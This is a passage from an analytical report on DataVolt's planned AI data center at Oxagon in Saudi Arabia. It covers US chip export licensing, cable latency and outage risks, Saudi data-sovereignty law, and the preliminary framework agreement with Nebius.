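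DataVolt would have to take licensing seriously even as a landlord. If Nebius rented four racks at Oxagon to a Chinese company's subsidiary, DataVolt and Nebius could both face questions about who should have obtained the license. DataVolt will probably want leases that require tenants to check who owns their customers and to keep records. A determined buyer could still use a shell company or divide its work among unconnected data centers to stay under the limit in each.

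Saudi Arabia's ties to China make some US officials more cautious. Fortune reported in 2025 that the kingdom has defense technology agreements with China and that Aramco has promoted its use of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Aramco has since bought 49% of Humain. The November rule covers only renting American chips to Chinese companies, not running Chinese models on them, but members of Congress may not find that distinction reassuring.

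A broader objection is that the US should not let too much important computing be built abroad. A foreign government could seize a data center or use it as leverage, and the Houthis could also attack one at Oxagon. To limit computing abroad, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule required American cloud companies with the widest form of approval to keep at least half of their AI computing in the US and to put no more than 7% in any one country outside a group of close allies.

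Supporters reply that the US would keep considerable leverage, because the owner would soon need American replacements for its chips. This argument is convincing for 31,000 GPUs in one building, but much less so for half a million, which could train very advanced models for years after a dispute stopped new deliveries. The administration may therefore approve the first 100 MW fairly easily but hesitate over the full campus.

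### DataVolt's confidence and its server agreement

In September, Nanda said DataVolt expected no trouble getting chips. That is plausible for the first building, because the administration favors sales to the Gulf, Humain already has an approval, and the tenants may handle the licenses themselves. But Nanda cited no chip quantity, buyer or license to support the claim, and spoke ten weeks before the November rule and Huang's resignation.

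Experts quoted by Hancock expect existing Gulf deals to survive the change at Nvidia. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed out that Humain's deal rests on an agreement between governments. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace expects Nvidia to honor its contracts but to pay more attention to compliance and announce fewer new deals. These forecasts are less reassuring for Oxagon because nobody has yet announced a chip order there.

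In May 2025 the American company Supermicro announced a multi-year partnership to supply AI server systems for DataVolt's campuses. News reports valued the deal at $20 billion. At $17 million to $33 million per megawatt for computing equipment, that would equip roughly 600 to 1,200 MW, far more than DataVolt is building anywhere. The figure also matches DataVolt's US investment plan from the same week, so some reports may have confused the two.

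Supermicro's servers would need an export license like any others, and its agreement with DataVolt doesn't give DataVolt the right to receive them. The agreement suggests that Supermicro is willing to fill orders, but it is weaker evidence that chips are on the way. If Nebius and other tenants bring their own servers, DataVolt may never spend more than a small part of the $20 billion.

### The promise to use no Chinese components

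Nanda's pledge to avoid Chinese components also rules out any "Chinese supply chain". Taken literally, the pledge is almost impossible to keep. China makes more than half of the world's printed circuit boards and about 90% of its rare-earth magnets, which are common in fan and pump motors, so even an American server probably contains some Chinese parts.

DataVolt could realistically promise to buy no finished equipment from Chinese companies for most of the building. It can get chillers from LG, and transformers and switchgear from European, Japanese, South Korean or Indian manufacturers, though it may wait longer and pay more.

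Avoiding Chinese equipment is harder for renewable power. China has more than 80% of every main stage of solar panel production, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). It also makes more than three-quarters of the world's batteries, and nearly all of the iron-phosphate type most common in large storage projects. Manufacturers in India, South Korea and the US could supply enough panels and batteries to run 100 MW around the clock. Finding 15 times as much for the full campus would be far more difficult, and many of those factories still buy materials from China.

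Leaving the panels and batteries to Enowa might satisfy US officials, who have worried more about Chinese equipment that handles data than about solar panels. G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in the company in 2024. A similar commitment covering servers, network equipment and control systems at Oxagon would be easier to check than Nanda's version and would probably help a license application more.

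### What would show that the chips are secured

The best evidence that American chips will go to Oxagon would be an export license that names the buyer, the number of chips and Oxagon as the destination. BIS normally keeps individual licenses confidential, so the news is more likely to come from the buyer. Nebius, which is listed in New York, would probably tell investors about a large approval. Giving Saudi Arabia the same status as the UAE would also help, but only if the tenants at Oxagon were on the approved list.

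A named chip owner matters almost as much, because the seller can't name a buyer on the application until a company has committed to buying the chips. A purchase order from Nebius for a stated number of GPUs at Oxagon would be such a commitment.

A delivery date would show whether the order fits the construction schedule. Humain received approval about six months after its first announcement with Nvidia. At that pace, the seller should apply by about April 2027 for chips to arrive in October, when Nanda expects the building to be complete. If no tenant has announced an order by mid-2027, DataVolt could finish the building on time but have no computers in it.

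## Selling the computing abroad

Nanda plans to sell all 1.5 GW at Oxagon to customers outside Saudi Arabia. Data would take only about a twentieth of a second to travel to London and back, so distance is less of an obstacle than finding customers. By early December 2026, DataVolt and Humain had announced only one, Nebius, and its preliminary agreement covers at most a thirtieth of the campus.

### What crosses the border

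A company exports computing without shipping anything physical out of the country. A customer in London sends instructions and data to Oxagon by fiber-optic cable, the chips there do the calculations, and the results come back the same way.

Selling computing abroad usually requires sending only a modest amount of data. Suppose the first 100 MW held 32,000 GPUs, each producing 10,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that AI models read and write) a second. At five bytes per token, they would together send out about 13 gigabits a second, well under 1% of what one pair of fibers in a modern subsea cable can carry. Training a model can require much more data, but a customer has to send most of it only once. A petabyte, or a million gigabytes, would take about 22 hours to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link.

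### How distance affects response times

Light travels through glass fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so every 1,000 km adds 5 milliseconds (ms) each way. The table gives rough distances from Oxagon to two European cities and the time a signal needs to get there and back. The cable routes run up the Red Sea, across Egypt by land and under the Mediterranean to Marseille.

| Route from Oxagon | Marseille | London |
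|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3,200 km, 32 ms | 4,000 km, 40 ms |
| Cable from a landing near Oxagon | 3,700 km, 37 ms | 5,000 km, 50 ms |
| Cable by way of Yanbu, to the south | 4,700 km, 47 ms | 6,000 km, 60 ms |

Saudi Arabia's communications ministry (MCIT) advertises a delay of about 30 ms to the more than 3 billion people who live within 5,000 km of the country. That figure can only be for a one-way trip, because light takes 25 ms to cover 5,000 km of fiber and network equipment adds a few milliseconds. Someone at that distance would wait at least 50 ms for a reply.

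These delays hardly matter for training, because the chips that constantly exchange data are in the same building. The customer checks on progress and collects the finished model after days or weeks.

Live responses are more sensitive to delay. A chatbot often takes several hundred milliseconds to start answering, so few users would notice another 50. In spoken conversation, people typically leave gaps of only about 200 ms between turns, so the same delay would be more noticeable. Delays also add up for AI agents. If an agent at Oxagon queried a London database 100 times in a row, the distance would add about 5 seconds.

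Nebius's customers have mainly used its service to train models, according to LeMagIT's *Data centers, entraînement, inférence, agents IA* (2026), and that work suits a remote campus. But Nebius is now investing in answering users' requests live and in AI agents, so a data center's distance from its users may matter more by the time Oxagon opens.

### The cables that serve Oxagon

Neom and DataVolt both describe Oxagon as already well connected. In its August release, Neom cited "subsea cable connectivity to Europe and Africa", and Martin reported that the project aims to use existing cables, but neither named a specific cable.

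No international cable appears to land at Oxagon. MCIT lists four Saudi landing cities: Jeddah, Yanbu and Thuwal on the Red Sea, and AlKhobar on the Gulf. The nearest landing of any kind is probably at Duba, the town south of Oxagon. The Saudi telecom company STC planned to run its Saudi Vision Cable along the coast from Jeddah through Yanbu and Duba to Haql, near the Jordanian border. That cable, or fiber buried on land, could carry Oxagon's data south to an international cable at Yanbu. The detour would add only about 10 ms to each round trip, but it would make Oxagon depend on one more link.

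MCIT counts more than 15 subsea cables landing in Saudi Arabia and expects the number of international routes to grow from three to seven by 2030. The most useful new cable for Oxagon may be Raman, which Google planned to run from India up the Red Sea to Aqaba in Jordan, with a landing at Duba. A land link through Israel would connect Raman to a second cable, Blue, which goes on to Italy, giving Oxagon a route to Europe that avoids Egypt. But the conflict in the Red Sea has delayed cable work. In late 2025 Raman was still unfinished, as was the Red Sea section of 2Africa, a cable that Meta and its partners are laying around Africa.

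### Cable cuts in the Red Sea and Egypt

| Date | Place | Likely cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2008 | Mediterranean, off Alexandria | Disputed | Egypt lost most of its internet capacity; service slowed in India and the Gulf |
| June 2022 | Egypt, on land | Damage to two cables | Several hours of disruption in East Africa, the Middle East and South Asia |
| February 2024 | Southern Red Sea, off Yemen | Anchor of the *Rubymar*, a cargo ship the Houthis had hit | Damage to three cables; the Hong Kong operator HGC estimated that it affected a quarter of the traffic; repairs took months |
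| September 2025 | Near Jeddah | A ship's anchor | Slower service in India, Pakistan and the UAE; Microsoft warned its cloud customers of delays |

For European customers, the older cable cuts in and near Egypt are probably a better guide to the risk than the two most recent incidents, in 2024 and 2025, because almost every existing cable between the Red Sea and Europe crosses Egypt. Data from Oxagon to Europe travels north, away from Yemen, so it would have avoided the damage in both years unless it had first gone south as far as Jeddah.

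Data for customers in India or East Africa would have to pass Yemen by undersea cable or go overland to the Gulf. Renewed fighting can keep repair ships away from the cables near Yemen for months.

If a cable were cut, a training run could continue, but a live service would slow or stop. Tenants that sell live services will therefore want at least two physically separate routes, and neither Neom nor DataVolt appears to have published a map showing that Oxagon has them.

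### Whose law applies to the data

The Global AI Hub Law is Saudi Arabia's answer to foreign customers who worry about its courts and police. It extends the idea of a "data embassy". Estonia, for example, keeps copies of important state records in a data center in Luxembourg, which has agreed to treat them much like an embassy. The Saudi version has three kinds of hub, according to MCIT.

| Type | Who it is for | What it offers |
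|---|---|---|
| Private hub | Foreign governments | A data center on Saudi soil with full sovereignty and diplomatic immunity |
| Extended hub | Foreign governments and private operators | The same protections for AI work, under an agreement between the two governments |
| Virtual hub | Private companies that provide AI services | Customers' data stays under the rules of the home country |

It is unclear whether the law is in force. The communications regulator, CST, published a draft for consultation in April 2025. In August 2026 MCIT called the law "new" and described its rules as "available", which suggests the government has approved it. But MCIT cited no royal decree or start date, and Saudi laws normally need a decree and publication in the official gazette. A tenant should ask to see the decree and the gazette notice before relying on the law.

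Without a hub, several countries could try to reach the same data. Suppose a German hospital rented computing from Nebius at Oxagon:

- Saudi police could order DataVolt to open the room, or order Nebius's local staff to hand over what is on the servers.
- Dutch courts could give orders to Nebius because it is a Dutch company.
- American prosecutors might be able to as well, since the CLOUD Act of 2018 covers data that a provider under US jurisdiction stores abroad, and Nebius has large operations in the US.
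- German regulators would still hold the hospital to EU privacy law. The EU does not appear to have recognized Saudi data protection as equivalent to its own, so the hospital would need extra contractual safeguards and a legal assessment of the Saudi rules.

A virtual hub would best suit a tenant like Nebius and is meant to remove the first of these problems, but it is uncertain how well it would do so. MCIT says in a footnote that law enforcement jurisdiction "follows the originating (guest) country", but the footnote is attached to the private hub, which is for governments. MCIT does not specify what Saudi police could do in a virtual hub during a criminal or national security case. The hardware would still be in Saudi Arabia, and a foreign customer would have little recourse if the state ignored its own law.

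Some customers will have concerns that no law can settle. In 2022 an American jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as a Saudi agent after he passed on information about the kingdom's critics. AI developers also worry about theft, since a finished model is a set of files that someone with access could copy. Recent Nvidia chips can reduce these risks by keeping data encrypted even while they process it. That may satisfy a company training a model on public text, but probably not a hospital, a bank or a defense ministry, at least until other foreign customers have used the law for a few years. US export rules may also keep out Chinese customers, whatever Saudi law allows.

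### Nanda's case for exports

Nanda told Martin that the world faces a shortage of computing for the next 10 years. In August 2026 he predicted that Saudi Arabia would become one of the largest exporters of computing within eight to 10 years, much as it is with oil, Arab News reported. He based the prediction on the country's energy, connectivity and geography.

There is good evidence of a shortage now. Nebius's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $980.8 million, nearly seven times what it was a year earlier, according to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд и безубыточность* (2026). Nebius would have grown faster if all of its planned sites had had power connections, according to *Bauverzug* (2026) on the German site FinanzNachrichten. This supports Nanda's view that energy is the bottleneck, and it favors Oxagon, where Enowa's substations are already in service.

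The claim about 10 years is much weaker. A shortage raises prices, which leads companies to build more data centers, and most of those take two or three years to build. Demand could grow faster than construction for a decade, but Nanda's confidence is not evidence that it will.

Cheap electricity gives Oxagon a fairly small advantage. If a European site paid an illustrative $100 per megawatt-hour and Oxagon paid the Saudi cloud tariff of $48, powering 100 MW of computing would cost about $46 million a year less at Oxagon. The chips for 100 MW might cost $1.7 billion to $3.3 billion and last five years, so leaving them idle for a month would waste $28 million to $55 million. A tenant could lose a year's electricity savings if the building opened a month late.

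The comparison with oil also makes exporting computing look more promising than it is. Oil companies have to drill where the oil is, but a data center can go anywhere with enough power and a data cable. At the illustrative rent of $130 per kilowatt a month, a full 1.5 GW campus would earn about $2.3 billion a year from tenants, plus $0.6 billion for electricity. Together, these would equal about 1.5% of the roughly $200 billion a year that Saudi Arabia has recently earned from oil exports. Most of what the final customers paid would go to foreign cloud providers and chipmakers.

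### Rival supply

Oxagon's closest competitors are in the Gulf. In May 2025, the Emirati company G42 and its American partners announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with more than three times the planned capacity of the Oxagon data center. Some American companies can now ship chips to the UAE without a license. Humain's planned 6 GW campus in Riyadh will also need tenants, and the company may find it awkward to promote both sites to the same foreign companies.

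Nebius has many other options. It is building a 240 MW data center at Béthune in northern France and preparing a gigawatt-scale project in Pennsylvania, according to ServerNews' *Nebius арендует до 50 МВт в дата-центре в городе будущего Неом* (2026). It has also started work on a gigawatt-scale campus of its own in Missouri, according to the Missouri Department of Economic Development's *Nebius breaks ground on gigawatt-scale AI factory in Independence*. Oxagon would be one of its smaller sites, and Nebius could drop it without much harm.

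European governments increasingly want AI computing inside their own borders, which is a problem for any exporter. When Vantage Data Centers (2026) announced that Nebius would install Nvidia equipment at its campus in Newport, Wales, it emphasized growing British demand for domestic AI. Customers who want domestic computing won't move to Oxagon for cheaper electricity. DataVolt's most likely customers are therefore companies that care mostly about price and speed, such as AI developers with large models to train, and businesses in the Middle East, South Asia and East Africa that have few large data centers nearby.

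### The agreement with Nebius

Humain and DataVolt announced the agreement on 22 October 2026, less than eight weeks after construction started. Under it, Nebius would take up to 50 MW, half of the first 100 MW, in phases from the fourth quarter of 2027. Arab News called the agreement Humain's "first commercial milestone", and Neom announced it in its newsroom as an international agreement that strengthens its data center capabilities.

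Nothing the companies have announced obliges Nebius to rent any space. Telecompaper and TradeArabia both described a "preliminary framework agreement". Such an agreement may require the two sides to keep their talks confidential, or to negotiate only with each other for a few months, but they usually set the rent and make the final commitment in a later lease. According to a DataVolt representative cited by ServerNews, the company's talks with Nebius had reached an "advanced stage" within six weeks of the start of construction but were not finished.

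DataVolt, Humain and Nebius have not published a minimum size, lease length, price or deposit. Nebius's other recent agreements have firmer terms. In June, the British data center company Kao Data (2026) announced a 10-year agreement with Nebius. On 30 November, Nebius announced a much larger contract with the Israeli property company Mega Or, according to 中财网's *Nebius获134MW数据中心新协议 AI算力增长获保障* (2026).

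| Data center owner | Capacity for Nebius | Terms announced |
|---|---|---|
| Kao Data, England | 22 MW | 10 years |
| AIB Data Centers, US (dpa-AFX) | 50 MW of IT capacity | Binding agreement |
| Mega Or, two sites | 134 MW of IT capacity | Seven years, with an option for five more; due by the second quarter of 2028 |
| DataVolt and Humain, Oxagon | Up to 50 MW | Preliminary framework |

Five and a half weeks after the Oxagon announcement, Nebius signed a contract with Mega Or for more than two and a half times as much capacity as it is considering at Oxagon, for delivery at around the same time. It was the third contract between the two companies, so Nebius already knew how Mega Or performs, but it has no such experience with DataVolt.

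Nebius would probably own the chips at Oxagon, or finance them in its own name. ServerNews reported that Nebius plans to install Nvidia-based equipment in the space it rents. Filling 50 MW would take roughly 16,000 to 24,000 GPUs, and the equipment would cost between $0.9 billion and $1.7 billion. Nebius can withdraw at little cost until it orders the chips, but once it had installed them it would have a strong reason to stay, because the equipment would cost far more than the rent.

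### What Nebius's finances and delays imply

Nebius is growing very fast on borrowed money. It made an operating profit of $50.4 million in the third quarter, but its interest bill was $112.5 million, according to 金融界's *股价跳水！Nebius(NBIS.US)全年营收指引不及预期、明年资本开支指引超400亿美元，难缓AI支出融资担忧* (2026). Its net loss for the quarter was $37.5 million. It plans capital spending of $40 billion to $45 billion in 2027, about 13 to 15 times its expected revenue for 2026.

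The equipment for Oxagon would be only 2% to 4% of that budget, so Nebius could afford it if the rest of its plan worked. But that plan depends on lenders and customers continuing to provide cash. Nebius secured a $3.5 billion loan facility through Citi in October, according to EconoTimes' *Nebius Secures Access to $3.5 Billion Citi Financing Facility* (2026). If money got tight, a preliminary agreement in a country where Nebius has no data center would be one of the easiest things to cut.

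Nebius also asks its own customers to pay early. About 70% of its second-quarter deals included prepayments, which covered 50% to 60% of the related capital spending, EconoTimes reported. 中财网 reported that prepayments would cover all of the capital spending for the Mega Or sites. If Nebius used its usual terms at Oxagon, it would need a customer willing to pay roughly $0.4 billion to $1 billion in advance for computing in Saudi Arabia, and the final lease may depend on finding one.

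In November, Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026) reported delays at other Nebius sites, and Nebius cut its revenue forecast for the year to about $3.1 billion. Some of the capacity it expected in 2026 will now open in 2027, when its engineers would otherwise be preparing for Oxagon. Because Nebius has lost revenue to missing power connections, it should value a site that has them, but it will also be wary of optimistic opening dates. DataVolt should expect Nebius to ask for compensation, or the right to leave, if the building is late.

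### Contracts that would prove demand

A binding lease with Nebius would be the first real proof if it had the fixed size and guaranteed payments that banks look for. A 50 MW lease on those terms would be worth about $78 million a year at the illustrative rent.

A contract between Nebius and a company that will use the chips itself would be even better. Nebius has a strong contract of this kind with Meta, which committed to $12 billion of computing at several locations and promised to buy up to $15 billion more if Nebius could not sell it to others, according to Reuters' *Nebius signs AI infrastructure deals with Meta worth up to $27 billion* (2026). If some of that capacity were at Oxagon, Meta, one of the world's richest companies, would in effect be guaranteeing demand there. Neither Meta nor Nebius has linked the contract to Saudi Arabia.

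A second foreign tenant would be stronger evidence for the export plan than a larger commitment from Nebius, especially if the tenant had no Saudi state investor and no other business to win from Humain or the PIF. A lease by Humain itself would show foreign demand only if Humain named the foreign customers it was serving.

Even a firm lease with Nebius would be little evidence that DataVolt can sell the whole campus's capacity. The company would need 30 contracts of that size to sell all 1.5 GW, and it does not appear to have announced a foreign customer for anything beyond the first 100 MW.
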